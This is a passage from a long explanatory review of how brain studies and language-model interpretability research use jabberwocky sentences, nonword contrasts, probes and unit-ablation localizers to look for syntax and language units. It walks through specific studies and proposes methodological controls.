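Most of these experiments use a violation design, which compares a word that breaks a rule or an expectation with a word that doesn't. The four-condition imaging experiments use a removal design, which compares text that has structure or word meaning with text that lacks it. The jabberwocky error studies combine the two designs by removing word meaning and then inserting an error.

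A violation design can show that people process a rule, because if they didn't, they would respond to "those her friends" as they do to "her friends". But their response may come from surprise or from an attempt to repair the sentence, and reading a correct sentence requires neither. Regel and colleagues describe an experiment by Coulson and colleagues in which improbable stimuli produced a late positive wave similar to the P600 that ungrammatical stimuli produce. The P600 might therefore belong to the P300 family, a group of positive waves that follow rare or informative events of any kind. Osterhout and Hagoort (1999) argue against this in *A Superficial Resemblance Does Not Necessarily Mean You Are Part of the Family*.

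Comparing grammatical sentences with violations can also miss the processing it is meant to reveal. Someone who reads "the dogs bark" or "the dogs barks" has to register that the subject is plural before reaching the verb. A neuron that tracks the plural would respond identically to "dogs" in both sentences, so comparing them might not reveal it.

A removal design can detect this ongoing work, but it changes more things at once. Nonwords are less predictable than real words, for example, so a difference in the brain's response to them may have nothing to do with meaning. *Probing LLM-brain alignment when structure dissociates from statistics* (Zhao and Brennan, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing jabberwocky sentences with shuffled versions that are equally unpredictable according to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In pilot data from 10 people, jabberwocky produced a P600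 compared with ordinary sentences, although it contained no grammatical errors.

Researchers have copied both designs in language models. A unit that responds to grammatical errors may not be one that the model uses to process correct sentences.

### Electrodes on the surface of the brain

Fedorenko, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlate of the construction of sentence meaning*, used a removal design with six epilepsy patients. Surgeons had placed electrodes directly on the patients' brains to find where their seizures began. The patients read strings of eight words or nonwords, one item at a time. The four conditions and the kind of memory test were the same as in the 2010 imaging study. The researchers measured activity between 70 and 170 cycles per second, which closely follows the firing of neurons under each electrode.

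The researchers used half of the data to select electrodes that responded more strongly to sentences than to nonword lists and whose activity rose over the course of a sentence. They then measured the responses in the other half. In four patients, 86 electrodes met the first condition, and 51 of these also met the second. The main analysis left out the other two patients because they had only two suitable electrodes each.

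Activity rose steadily from the first word of a sentence to the eighth, but it did not rise during nonword lists. During jabberwocky sentences, it rose over the first three items and then declined, and word lists produced a similar pattern. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest that readers first try to interpret what they see and give up once they realize it has no coherent meaning.

An imaging study could not have shown this, because the weaker average response it measures for jabberwocky could mean either that readers process the whole sentence less intensely or that they start normally and stop early. The recordings suggest that stopping early explains at least part of the weaker response. This strengthens the objection that an area for syntax might respond less to jabberwocky simply because readers do less parsing.

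The study offers little support for a syntax-only area. Jabberwocky has much more syntactic structure than a word list, so a site that handled only syntax should respond more to jabberwocky, even if readers give up halfway through. None of the 51 electrodes responded significantly more to jabberwocky, and in each of the four patients the average response was stronger to word lists.

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that the steady rise reflects the growing meaning of the sentence. They reject effort and predictability as explanations for much the same reasons as in the imaging studies. The evidence that the rise depends on structure is weaker than the evidence that it depends on real words. The increase from the first two words to the last two was larger for sentences than for jabberwocky (p = 0.017) or word lists, but the difference from word lists was only marginally significant (p = 0.054).

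It is also unclear whether the rise pauses when a phrase or clause is complete. Fedorenko and colleagues saw no substantial drop at the ends of clauses. Other recordings from inside the skull found that activity drops when words can merge into a phrase, which is closer to the model that Pallier and colleagues proposed.

The pattern looked similar in the frontal lobe and on the side of the temporal lobe. Nine electrodes on the underside of the temporal lobe seemed more specialized, showing a build-up only for sentences, but they were in only two patients. Woolnough, Donos and colleagues (2023), in *Spatiotemporally distributed frontotemporal networks for sentence reading*, later recorded from patients reading ordinary sentences and sentences that lacked meaning or structure. They found two networks with different functions, both spread across frontal and temporal cortex. Areas with different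 roles may therefore be intermingled rather than separated into one region for syntax and another for meaning.

### Grammar in single neurons

The electrodes in the 2016 study had exposed surfaces at least 2.3 millimetres wide, so each still combined the activity of many neurons. Much thinner wires can record from individual neurons. In *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues (2026) used such wires to record from over 1,000 neurons in 21 patients who read and listened to 152 sentences of two to five words. The researchers used only grammatical sentences because they worried that errors would add brain activity that could mask subtler effects. They used pairs of sentences that differed in a feature such as singular versus plural.

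A statistical model for each neuron predicted its firing from the letters or sounds, word meanings and grammar of the sentence. Removing one group of features at a time showed how much worse the predictions became without it. Some neurons responded to very specific features. For example, one responded to the letter "w" in the middle or at the end of a written word but not at the beginning, and another to the "sh" sound in speech.

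The researchers found nothing as specific for grammar. Some neurons in the middle temporal and inferior frontal areas responded to both reading and listening, and grammatical features helped predict the firing of several of them. One fired slightly more for questions than for statements. But no neuron responded strongly to just one higher-level feature. The journal eLife judged the evidence for the main claims incomplete, partly because the analysis did not establish how many neurons encode each feature. Doctors chose the recording sites for medical reasons, and most of the fine wires were in the medial temporal lobe, outside the classic language areas.

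A study of speech found more specialization. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) reports that Jing Cai and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in eight epilepsy patients during ordinary conversation. Activity just before the patients spoke predicted properties of what they were about to say. Some neurons reflected the meanings and roles of individual words, while others reflected how words group into phrases. Sares, in *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain*, reports that about 9 percent of the neurons tracked a word's part of speech and about 16 percent tracked how deeply the word was nested in the sentence. In 2025, Fedorenko knew of no such neurons. The ones Cai's team found were scattered across regions, which could explain why imaging had not found them.

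Sares adds that the groups of neurons overlapped very little, but this alone is weak evidence that the brain keeps the features separate. If 9 percent of neurons tracked one feature and 16 percent independently tracked the other, about 1.4 percent would track both by chance. Planning speech may use different neurons from reading, so the results don't necessarily conflict with those of Lakretz and colleagues.

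Natural conversation also makes it hard to separate grammar from meaning. Nouns tend to name things and verbs tend to name actions, so a neuron that seems to track parts of speech may partly track meaning. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) used word lists and nonwords as controls to study how single neurons encode word meaning. A similar test with jabberwocky could show whether the neurons that track parts of speech still distinguish nouns from verbs when the words are invented.

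## How language models handle nonsense sentences

Hashemzadeh, Kaufeld and colleagues (2020) write in *From Language to Language-ish* that psycholinguists and neuroscientists widely accept that jabberwocky sentences contain no word or sentence meaning. This is slightly too strong even for people, and it is a riskier assumption for a language model, which receives tokens instead of words and has learned from far more text than anyone could read.

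### Testing syntactic probes on jabberwocky

Researchers used jabberwocky early on to test a popular claim that transformers encode a sentence's parse tree, the network of grammatical links between its words. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" each link to "chased", so they are two steps apart. Each "the" links to its noun, so the two are four steps apart.

The evidence that language models represent syntax came from probes, which are small models that researchers train to predict a linguistic property from a larger model's internal activity. Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained a probe to predict the number of steps between each pair of words in a sentence's syntax tree. Its success suggested that the larger model's activity contained the tree. But a probe could also predict many links in the tree from what the words mean. For example, it could link "dogs" and "cats" to "chase" because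 dogs often chase cats.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether probes use only syntax by training them on 9,444 ordinary English sentences and evaluating them on jabberwocky, in which nonwords replace real words. They started with pronounceable nonwords that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility, and added regular endings to make plurals, past tenses and so on. They then took about 1,400 sentences with known parse trees and replaced words with nonwords of the same grammatical type wherever they had one. The correct trees stayed the same, so a probe that used only syntax should have done equally well on both versions.

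All the probes did worse on jabberwocky sentences. The researchers tested three models: BERT and RoBERTa, which use the context on both sides of a word, and GPT-2, which uses only the context before it. For one type of probe, the share of correct links identified fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. With BERT, it still beat the best baseline without sentence context by 20.4 points. The researchers scored the other type, Hewitt and Manning's, by the correlation between predicted and true distances. They compared it with a baseline that always gave the most common tree for a sentence of that length. With BERT, the probe's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037. With GPT-2, the probe scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

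Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the earlier probing results were not good evidence that models encode syntax, because the probes had partly relied on meaning. They did not conclude that the models lack syntax. A probe trained on ordinary text may learn to use meaning even if the model's activity also contains a purely grammatical signal. To test for that signal, researchers would have to train the probe on jabberwocky too, but this study didn't have enough nonwords.

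Part of the drop may come from tokenization rather than meaning. When a word was split into several tokens, the probe received only the activity at the first one. Nonwords are split more often than common words, so the probe would more often have received the activity at only a fragment of the word. This is a bigger problem for GPT-2, because its activity at the first token can't reflect the word's ending.

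In a follow-up without invented words, *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) made nonsense in five languages by replacing content words with real words that occur in the same grammatical context elsewhere. The study scored probes on how often they found both the right link and its grammatical label. Across the languages, this score fell by 3.1 to 8.3 points for a multilingual version of BERT and by 6.0 to 13.5 points for a multilingual model that reads from left to right. The share of words linked to the right partner fell by 3.6 points for both RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are English-only. The probes and scores differ from those in the 2021 study, so the comparison with its 15.4-point drop is rough, but it suggests that much of that drop came from the nonwords themselves and not from the loss of a sensible meaning. The results therefore support a weaker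 form of the claim that models encode much of the parse tree, although a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information.

### Recovering meaning from nonsense text

The probing studies treated jabberwocky as text without meaning. More recent work shows that some models can recover much of the original meaning. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) took 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens each. They replaced the content words with nonwords that resembled few English words, always using the same nonword for the same original word. They kept the function words, word endings, numerals, punctuation and capital letters, then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to translate each passage into regular English.

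To score a translation, the researchers used another model to convert it and the original into vectors, then measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning identical. The average score was 0.59, and individual passages ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. Any two podcast transcripts resemble each other somewhat, so the researchers also compared each translation with a random original of the same genre. That comparison gave 0.43. The gap of 0.16 is clear evidence that the model recovered something specific to each passage. But the score is crude in the middle of its range, where a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details.

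Memorization explains the best result, a near-perfect reconstruction of a passage from *Great Expectations*, but not the whole effect. Lupyan and Yang compared nine unpublished student essays with nine passages on the same topics from sources such as Wikipedia. The essays scored 0.61 and the published passages 0.69, a difference that was not statistically reliable in such a small sample.

The average score hardly changed when the researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK" and kept only their endings, so the information didn't have to come from the nonwords either. Removing auxiliary verbs and prepositions as well lowered the score. A companion paper, *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* by Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), shows how much a single real word can add. One example is a Reddit post asking whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 model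 turned the nonsense version into a question about the flavouring MSG in a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", it produced a question about smoked beef in a Dutch supermarket.

Lupyan and Yang conclude that any system that can translate nonsense sentences must tightly integrate syntax, word meaning and world knowledge, without "firewalls" between them. The results show that information about sentence structure can influence a model's choice of words, but not that the same units process structure and meaning. The model could produce the same translation if one group of units identified the grammar and passed the result to another group that worked out the topic. Distinguishing these possibilities requires recording from units or disabling them.

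The task also makes meaning easier to recover than a localizer does, for two reasons. First, the model had a long passage to work with, whereas a localizer usually presents short, unrelated sentences. In a separate test that revealed passages one sentence at a time, translations improved as the model saw more context. Second, GPT-5.1 worked through intermediate steps before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning did badly, and models trained only to predict text couldn't do the task at all. A model that reads one jabberwocky sentence in a single pass, as in most localizer studies, probably recovers much less of the meaning.

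People can recover some meaning too. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a jabberwocky children's story of about 600 words. Afterwards, 38 percent chose "an insect" as the meaning of the nonword that had replaced "cricket", compared with none of those who hadn't read it.

### Tokens inside nonwords

The extra tokens in nonwords can distort a contrast, as the jabberwocky sentence from the 2010 imaging study shows. The split below is a plausible one, but the exact pieces depend on the model:

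| Condition | Tokens (a plus sign joins pieces of one word) | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The / dog / chased / the / cat / all / day / long | 8 |
| Jabberwocky sentence | The / g+ou / tw+up+ed / the / v+ag / all / l+us / r+all | 14 |

Suppose a unit has an activity of 1 for function words and 0 for everything else, and a researcher averages its activity over all tokens. The sentence and the jabberwocky string contain the same three function words, but the sentence has 8 tokens and the jabberwocky has 14, so the unit averages 0.38 for the sentence and 0.21 for the jabberwocky. This difference comes only from the number of tokens, but it would look like a preference for real words.

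The pieces can also have meanings of their own. Here, "up", "us" and "all" are English words, though a human reader would not look for them inside "twuped", "lus" and "rall". Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, segmented tens of thousands of words from each of 41 languages and found that words that share a token are more similar in meaning than expected by chance. A model could therefore learn to associate some meaning even with a fragment of a word.

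Nonwords may not suggest the same meanings to models as to people. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave five models a task that Italian speakers had already done, choosing which of two nonwords was closer in meaning to a real word. The models' choices matched those of individual people 48.5 to 58.8 percent of the time, and only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt was significantly above chance. A much simpler program that uses every overlapping letter sequence in a word reached 66.3 percent. Tokenization may explain the difference. GPT-4o splits the nonword "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which isolates a real Italian ending for small things, but it splits "silargloipe" into four pieces with no such clue. Weak Italian is another possible explanation, since four of the five models were trained mainly on English. The experiment also had only 50 items.

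Models also have to assemble tokens into words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process in Meta's Llama2-7B to one of its earliest layers, where information from a word's earlier tokens combines with the last one. They could tell with high accuracy from early activity alone whether the assembly had succeeded. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) likewise found that the same model's activity at the last token distinguishes real words from nonwords. A unit that responds when tokens form a known word would respond more to sentences than to nonword lists, so a localizer could select it even though it does not process grammar or sentence meaning.

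### Unfamiliar text and remaining clues

Almost nothing in a model's training data looks like a jabberwocky sentence, so a unit may respond differently to one simply because the text is unusual. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared how 16 models process all four localizer conditions. For each model, they measured how different its activity was for every pair of strings, then checked how strongly these differences correlated between models. Agreement was highest for natural sentences and was still about 0.48 when one content word was a nonword. It fell to 0.38 for word lists, 0.34 for jabberwocky sentences and 0.31 for nonword lists. These last three values were closer together with a second set of materials.

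Models differ more in how they process nonsense than in how they process ordinary text, so a jabberwocky result from one model may not hold for another. Subtracting nonword lists from jabberwocky sentences removes some of the effect of unfamiliarity because both are strange, but subtracting jabberwocky from real sentences does not. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) uses jabberwocky to check that an ablation result doesn't depend on familiar text.

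Single sentences contain the same kinds of clues that let GPT-5.1 translate whole passages, but fewer of them. The "-ed" in "twuped" suggests a past-tense verb, and "all" before "lus rall" suggests a length of time. A nonword's spelling can also be a clue. Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained an older type of language model that reads words letter by letter, then gave it Dutch sentences with nonwords in place of the content words. The model predicted the next word of the original sentence about as well as when it read the original itself. The nonwords closely resembled the words they replaced ("wanzen" for "mannen", meaning men), so the model may have identified those words from the spelling. Or it may have relied mostly on sentence structure in both cases, since all the sentences had the same structure.

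### Controls for a jabberwocky contrast

The simplest control is to match the number of tokens, word by word, between the real and nonsense versions, which requires some longer or rarer real words that also split into several tokens. *From Tokens to Words* offers a stricter method, making nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words while keeping those that start or end a word in the same position. The two conditions then contain much the same tokens and differ mainly in whether the tokens form a word.

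Researchers can also bypass the tokenizer by inserting a made-up vector where a real token's vector would go. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes nonwords made this way. In one Llama model, these vectors were as far from the centre of a set of real tokens as the real tokens were (1.11 in both cases), but much less similar to their nearest neighbour in the vocabulary (0.23 compared with 0.68). Each nonword takes up one position and doesn't accidentally contain any English. However, the model has never received such a vector before, which makes the problem of unfamiliarity worse.

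Replacing content words with other real words keeps every token familiar. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by shuffling words within narrow grammatical categories, such as plural nouns. But matching categories doesn't guarantee good grammar, because "sleep" can't take an object and "devour" needs one. When Arps and colleagues also matched the grammatical links around each word, annotators rated 78 percent of the English sentences as grammatical, compared with 36 percent for an older method that matched only word categories and forms. The sentences may also make sense by accident. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) reports that existing collections of supposedly nonsensical sentences contain many that are perfectly sensible and few that are pure nonsense.

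Nonwords and swapped real words each leave a different problem unsolved, so a unit that responds more strongly to sentences than to lists with both is a much better candidate for processing syntax than one tested with either alone. The nonword lists should contain the same nonwords as the jabberwocky sentences, so that any meaning carried by parts of the nonwords is present in both conditions. It also helps to have the model predict the words that were replaced and to discard sentences where it often succeeds.

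Researchers need several independent nonword vocabularies. If "twuped" always replaces "chased", a unit that responds to the token "up" can look like a unit that responds to verbs. Selecting units with one vocabulary and testing them with others exposes this mistake, while adding more sentences with the same nonwords does not. When Arps and colleagues ran a similar check with real-word replacements, probe scores varied very little between random choices of words (standard deviation of at most 0.35 points). Individual units could vary much more, because a probe combines information from many units and an odd response in one has little effect on its score.

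## Finding language units by comparing sentences with nonword lists

The human language localizer needs almost no changes to run on a language model. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used 240 sentences and 240 nonword lists from the neuroscientists' materials to find the units that responded more to the sentences. They then switched those units off, which can't be done with brain imaging.

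### The procedure

1. Feed the model all 480 strings. Each has 12 words or nonwords, but nonwords split into more tokens, so the researchers cut every string to at most 12 tokens.
2. Record every unit at the output of every layer, at the last token of the string. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units.
3. For each unit, compute how reliably its activity differs between the two conditions, using Welch's t.
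4. Rank the units by t and keep the highest. In this model, the top 1 percent is 1,310 units.
5. Ablate those units by setting them to zero and give the model language tests. Repeat with equally many units drawn at random from the rest.

Welch's t divides the difference between two averages by its statistical uncertainty:

t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

M₁ is the unit's average activity over the sentences, s₁ is the standard deviation (how much the activity varies from one sentence to the next), and n₁ is the number of sentences. M₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for the nonword lists.

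As an invented example, suppose a unit averages 0.9 over the 240 sentences and 0.6 over the 240 lists, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The denominator of t is √(0.36/240 + 0.64/240), or about 0.0645, so t is 0.3/0.0645, or about 4.6. A second unit differs by 3 between the conditions, ten times as much, but its standard deviations are 12 and 16. Its t is about 2.3, so it ranks lower.

A list of 12 nonwords has far more than 12 tokens, so truncation probably removes about half of it and often falls in the middle of a nonword. A sentence loses little or nothing. The localizer therefore compares the end of a nearly complete sentence with what may be a fragment of a nonword, which further favours units that respond to complete words.

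Second, the 131,072 units are not independent. Each layer's output is the residual stream, so the units are 4,096 positions in one vector, read at 32 depths. Setting a position to zero at a late layer erases everything the earlier layers added there.

### How much damage the ablations did

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the language tests on ten models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), including two versions of GPT-2 and several Llama and Gemma models. SyntaxGym has 30 sets of syntax items. BLiMP has 67 sets of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, so guessing scores 50 percent. GLUE tests broader understanding, such as judging whether a review is positive. The table shows averages of the scores the researchers reported for each model, in percent.

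| Test | No ablation | Top 0.125% of language units | Top 1% of language units | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 62.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 71.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

The damage also shows in what the models write. All five intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool". With random units missing instead, four of the five models still gave the usual ending, but Gemma-2B changed the dog to a lamb.

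Models differed in how many units had to be removed before their SyntaxGym scores fell. Removing 46 units from Gemma-2B lowered its score from 80 to 38 percent. Removing 163 units from Llama-3.1-8B had no effect, and its score fell to 54 percent only after 1,310 were removed.

The researchers also recorded the selected units' responses to new strings from all four conditions of the human experiments, to avoid selecting and testing the units on the same data. The units' average response profile resembled that of the brain's language network, with the strongest response to sentences. Randomly chosen units had a different profile. The selected units also responded more to language than to arithmetic equations, computer code or random characters.

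This is good evidence that the units respond selectively to language and that setting them to zero damages something important, but much weaker evidence that the damage is specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input, and so can't perform any task posed in words. The two patients who judged pictures well after losing most of their language could see what they were judging. A text-only model receives every task in words, so its failure on all of them could mean that it has lost only language or that it has stopped working altogether.

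In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) identified important groups of units without contrasting language with a control condition. They borrowed a method that brain researchers use to find areas that become active together, and applied it to three models reading news, encyclopedia entries, mathematics and code. Switching off certain groups of units, typically less than 2 percent of the total, badly damaged the models. A small set of units can therefore be critical even if it was not selected for language.

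### Localizers for reasoning and social understanding

If localizers work in models as they do in brains, they should also find units for other abilities, and AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for two. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared unit activity on 100 hard arithmetic problems (such as 151 + 192) with activity on 100 easy ones (such as 7 + 15). To find units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, they compared activity on ten stories about a character with a false belief with activity on ten about an outdated photograph, map or other record.

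The researchers saw signs of specialized reasoning units in three of ten models and of social units in four. In one of Alibaba's Qwen models, ablating the social units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 82 to 77 percent, while ablating random units lowered it to 47. Some of the negative results are weak evidence because the models were already poor at the tasks. Before any ablation, Falcon-7B scored 25 percent on the four-choice mathematics test, which is chance level.

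Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed up with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. The team, which included two of the original researchers, used the same two localizers and ablated the top 1 percent of units. As a second control, they ablated the bottom 1 percent. They also drew the random units 15 times per model instead of three, and used three tests for each ability instead of one.

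Ablating the top units did not lower scores significantly more than ablating the controls on any test. On the main mathematics test, ablating the bottom units lowered scores significantly more than ablating either the top or the random units. The localizers also did not separate mathematics from social reasoning. Ablating the mathematics units lowered scores on all three social reasoning tests more than ablating the social units did.

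The bottom units have the most negative t, which means that they respond reliably more to easy arithmetic problems than to hard ones. A unit that responds equally to both has a t near zero and ranks in the middle. Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active ones and find their effect unexpected, but it is less surprising given that these units may well help with arithmetic. The bottom 1 percent is therefore a poor stand-in for uninvolved units. The localizers also failed the comparison with random units, which doesn't have this problem.

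The stimuli may explain part of the failure. Hard and easy sums both require arithmetic, so the subtraction removes much of what they share. The social localizer has only ten stories of each kind. With so few, about 1 percent of unresponsive units would have a t above 2.55 by chance, which is enough to fill the entire selection. Jamaa and colleagues recommend using broader sets of stimuli and recording units inside each layer as well as at its output.

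Their study did not retest the language units, so it doesn't overturn the language result. But it removes one reason to trust that result, which was that the same method works for other abilities.

### Outlier units and ablation by zero

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, challenge the language result itself. They point out that some units, known as outliers, have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Models depend on these units so heavily that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activity will tend to pick outliers, because their large values produce large differences. Setting them to zero would then severely impair the model, whether or not they are involved in language.

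The first half of this argument doesn't work as stated, because the localizer ranks units by t-statistic, not by the raw difference between conditions. If all of a unit's values become 20 times larger, the difference and its standard error both grow 20-fold, so t stays the same. Outlier units could still rank high for another reason, such as responding consistently to some kind of token that is more common in one condition. It is easy to check whether they do by listing the selected units and their typical values.

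The second half is stronger, and random units are a poor control for it. Suppose a model with 131,072 units has 96 outliers. A random 1 percent of units will contain about one outlier, but the top 1 percent of a ranking that happens to place outliers near the top could contain dozens. The comparison would then show a large difference between "language" and random units caused only by the outliers.

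The original scores contain a hint of this. In Gemma-2B, ablating 184 random units left the SyntaxGym score at 79.5 percent, but ablating 368, or 1 percent of units, lowered it to 65.9. No other model lost more than 3.3 points on this test when a random 1 percent was ablated. The 65.9 is an average over three random draws, so a single draw scoring about 39 could explain it if the other two scored near 79.5. The model scored close to 39 without its top 46 language units. One random draw that happened to include a few critical units would produce this pattern, but confirming it would require the separate scores for each draw.

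In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, the SyntaxGym score fell from 83 to 80, 71, 67 and 56 percent as the researchers ablated more of the model's language units. This gradual decline is more consistent with many units each making a small contribution than with a few outliers making large ones.

Hanna and colleagues also object to replacing a unit's value with zero, because this can make the model's activity abnormal. Using the unit's average value is less harmful, and they consider its value on another real input better still.

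Even values taken from real inputs can combine into an abnormal state. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose that two units always take values within a circle of radius 1, and that one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first value from one input with the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so never occurs normally, even though each value does. Grant and colleagues measured such shifts with several common intervention methods. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and can even produce the result the researcher expected for the wrong reason.

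The last objection is that damaging a set of units can show that the units are necessary but not that the set is complete, because breaking one part of a mechanism is enough to stop it. Hanna and colleagues therefore searched for circuits, which are small parts of a model that can still do a task when everything else is ablated. They found little overlap even between the circuits for different grammatical tasks.

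### Chinese and English units in 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how far such findings depend on the details of measurement across 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, they looked for units specific to Chinese or English. This is a different contrast from sentences against nonwords, but it also relies on selecting units and ablating them.

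The study used 44 matching sentences in each language, 32 to select units and 12 to test them. It ranked units by multiplying each unit's activity by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the unit would affect the model's predictions. It then set the top units to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language.

Ablating the Chinese units hurt performance on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models. In one example, it made a Chinese sentence far harder for Llama-3.1-8B to predict but barely changed how well the model predicted an English sentence. Ablating the English units hurt performance on English significantly more than on Chinese in only five models. A full double dissociation requires both results, so only those five models showed one.

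Wu and colleagues also added the two effects, and the sum was significantly positive in every model. A positive sum is weaker evidence than two positive effects, because a large effect can outweigh a reversed one. In Llama-3.1-70B, selectivity was +8.8 for the Chinese units and −4.2 for the English units, so the sum is positive even though ablating the "English" units harmed Chinese more than English. Chinese may simply be more fragile in this model, so that any damage hurts it more, and a double dissociation is supposed to rule out that explanation.

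The conclusion also depended on how the researchers measured a unit's importance. In nine models, they ranked the units again by how much more active they were for one language than for the other, which is closer to what a localizer does. The Chinese units and the English units were now each selective in seven of the nine models. These counts show no asymmetry, although Wu and colleagues say that it flips.

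The two rankings disagree because a unit can be very active for a language without affecting the model's predictions. The localizer ranks units by activity alone, so it can also select units that don't affect predictions. The audit is limited too, because it used only 12 test sentences per language and its ablations also set units to zero. Some of the 12 models without a double dissociation might show one with more data.

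### Replies to the objections

In their published results, AlKhamissi and colleagues compare their language units only with random ones, which doesn't settle the outlier question. The closest thing to a reply is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Han, Andreas and colleagues accept the objection to zero ablation and change the method. One of the senior researchers is Evelina Fedorenko, who led the development of the human localizer.

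Han and colleagues studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of inputs with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", instead of comparing sentences with nonwords. They then used attribution patching to quickly estimate how much each unit contributes to the difference in the answer, and kept the top 0.1 percent of units. These units are inside each layer, not in the residual stream.

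The units were tested by replacing each one's value with its value on the other input of the pair. Replacing units selected with one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percent on average, and on tasks from other domains by less than 0.5 percent. Replacing units for formal reasoning lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0 percent, and on tasks from other domains by 3.0 percent. These results show a double dissociation between language and reasoning, which the original study lacked.

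However, the swap partly favours this outcome. A unit that helps the model read the plus sign has nearly the same value for "86 + 15" as for "86 + 16". Replacing one value with the other changes almost nothing, so the unit will look irrelevant to arithmetic even if the model needs it. The swap tests whether units carry the information that distinguishes the two inputs, not whether the task depends on them. Han and colleagues report similar results when they set the units to their average or to zero, which avoids this problem, so the separation between language and reasoning is fairly convincing in these models.

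The new study chose different units by a different measure, so it doesn't show that the original 1 percent chosen by the sentence-versus-nonword localizer were language units. But the result makes it more plausible that language units exist for a good localizer to find.

### Controls for a localizer study

Each of these problems suggests a control that a study of model units can include at little cost:

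- Compare the selected units with random units from the same layers that have similar typical values, and repeat the test with known outliers left out.
- Ablate with the average and with values from other inputs as well as with zero, and measure how far the model's activity moves from its normal range.
- Rank the units by their effect on the answer as well as by t, and report how much the two selections overlap.
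- Run the whole procedure with the labels "sentence" and "nonword list" shuffled, which shows how much damage a meaningless selection of the same size does.
- Include units with t near zero, since the bottom of the ranking contains units with a strong preference for the other condition.
- Test abilities that the units should not affect, and look for a second set of units with the reverse effect. The model has to score well above chance on all the tests before the ablation.
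- Ablate everything except the selected units to see whether they are enough for the task.

The sentences and nonword lists also need matching token counts, as in a jabberwocky contrast. Both should end in a complete word or nonword because researchers record activations at the last token.

### Language as a whole

A localizer that passed every one of these controls would still find units for language in general, because its contrast combines syntax with meaning.

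The ablation scores don't separate syntax from meaning either. SyntaxGym scores fell by 46 points and GLUE scores by only 15, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the units mainly serve syntax. The models averaged only 57 percent on GLUE before ablation, so those scores had less room to fall. BLiMP tests word forms and meaning as well as syntax.

AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged over all the selected units, so the response profile has the same ambiguity as a voxel. But in a model, researchers can measure each unit's response to every string, so they can compute two more contrasts for each of the 1,310 selected units, jabberwocky sentences minus nonword lists and word lists minus nonword lists. Units that score high on the first and near zero on the second would be candidates for syntax. Researchers could also replace the nonword lists with ungrammatical sentences, which keeps real words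 in both conditions and makes grammar the main difference between them.

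## Finding grammar units by comparing correct with incorrect sentences

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compared correct with incorrect sentences to find grammar units in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The team includes Fedorenko and Greta Tuckute, a co-author of the study that first applied the language localizer to models.

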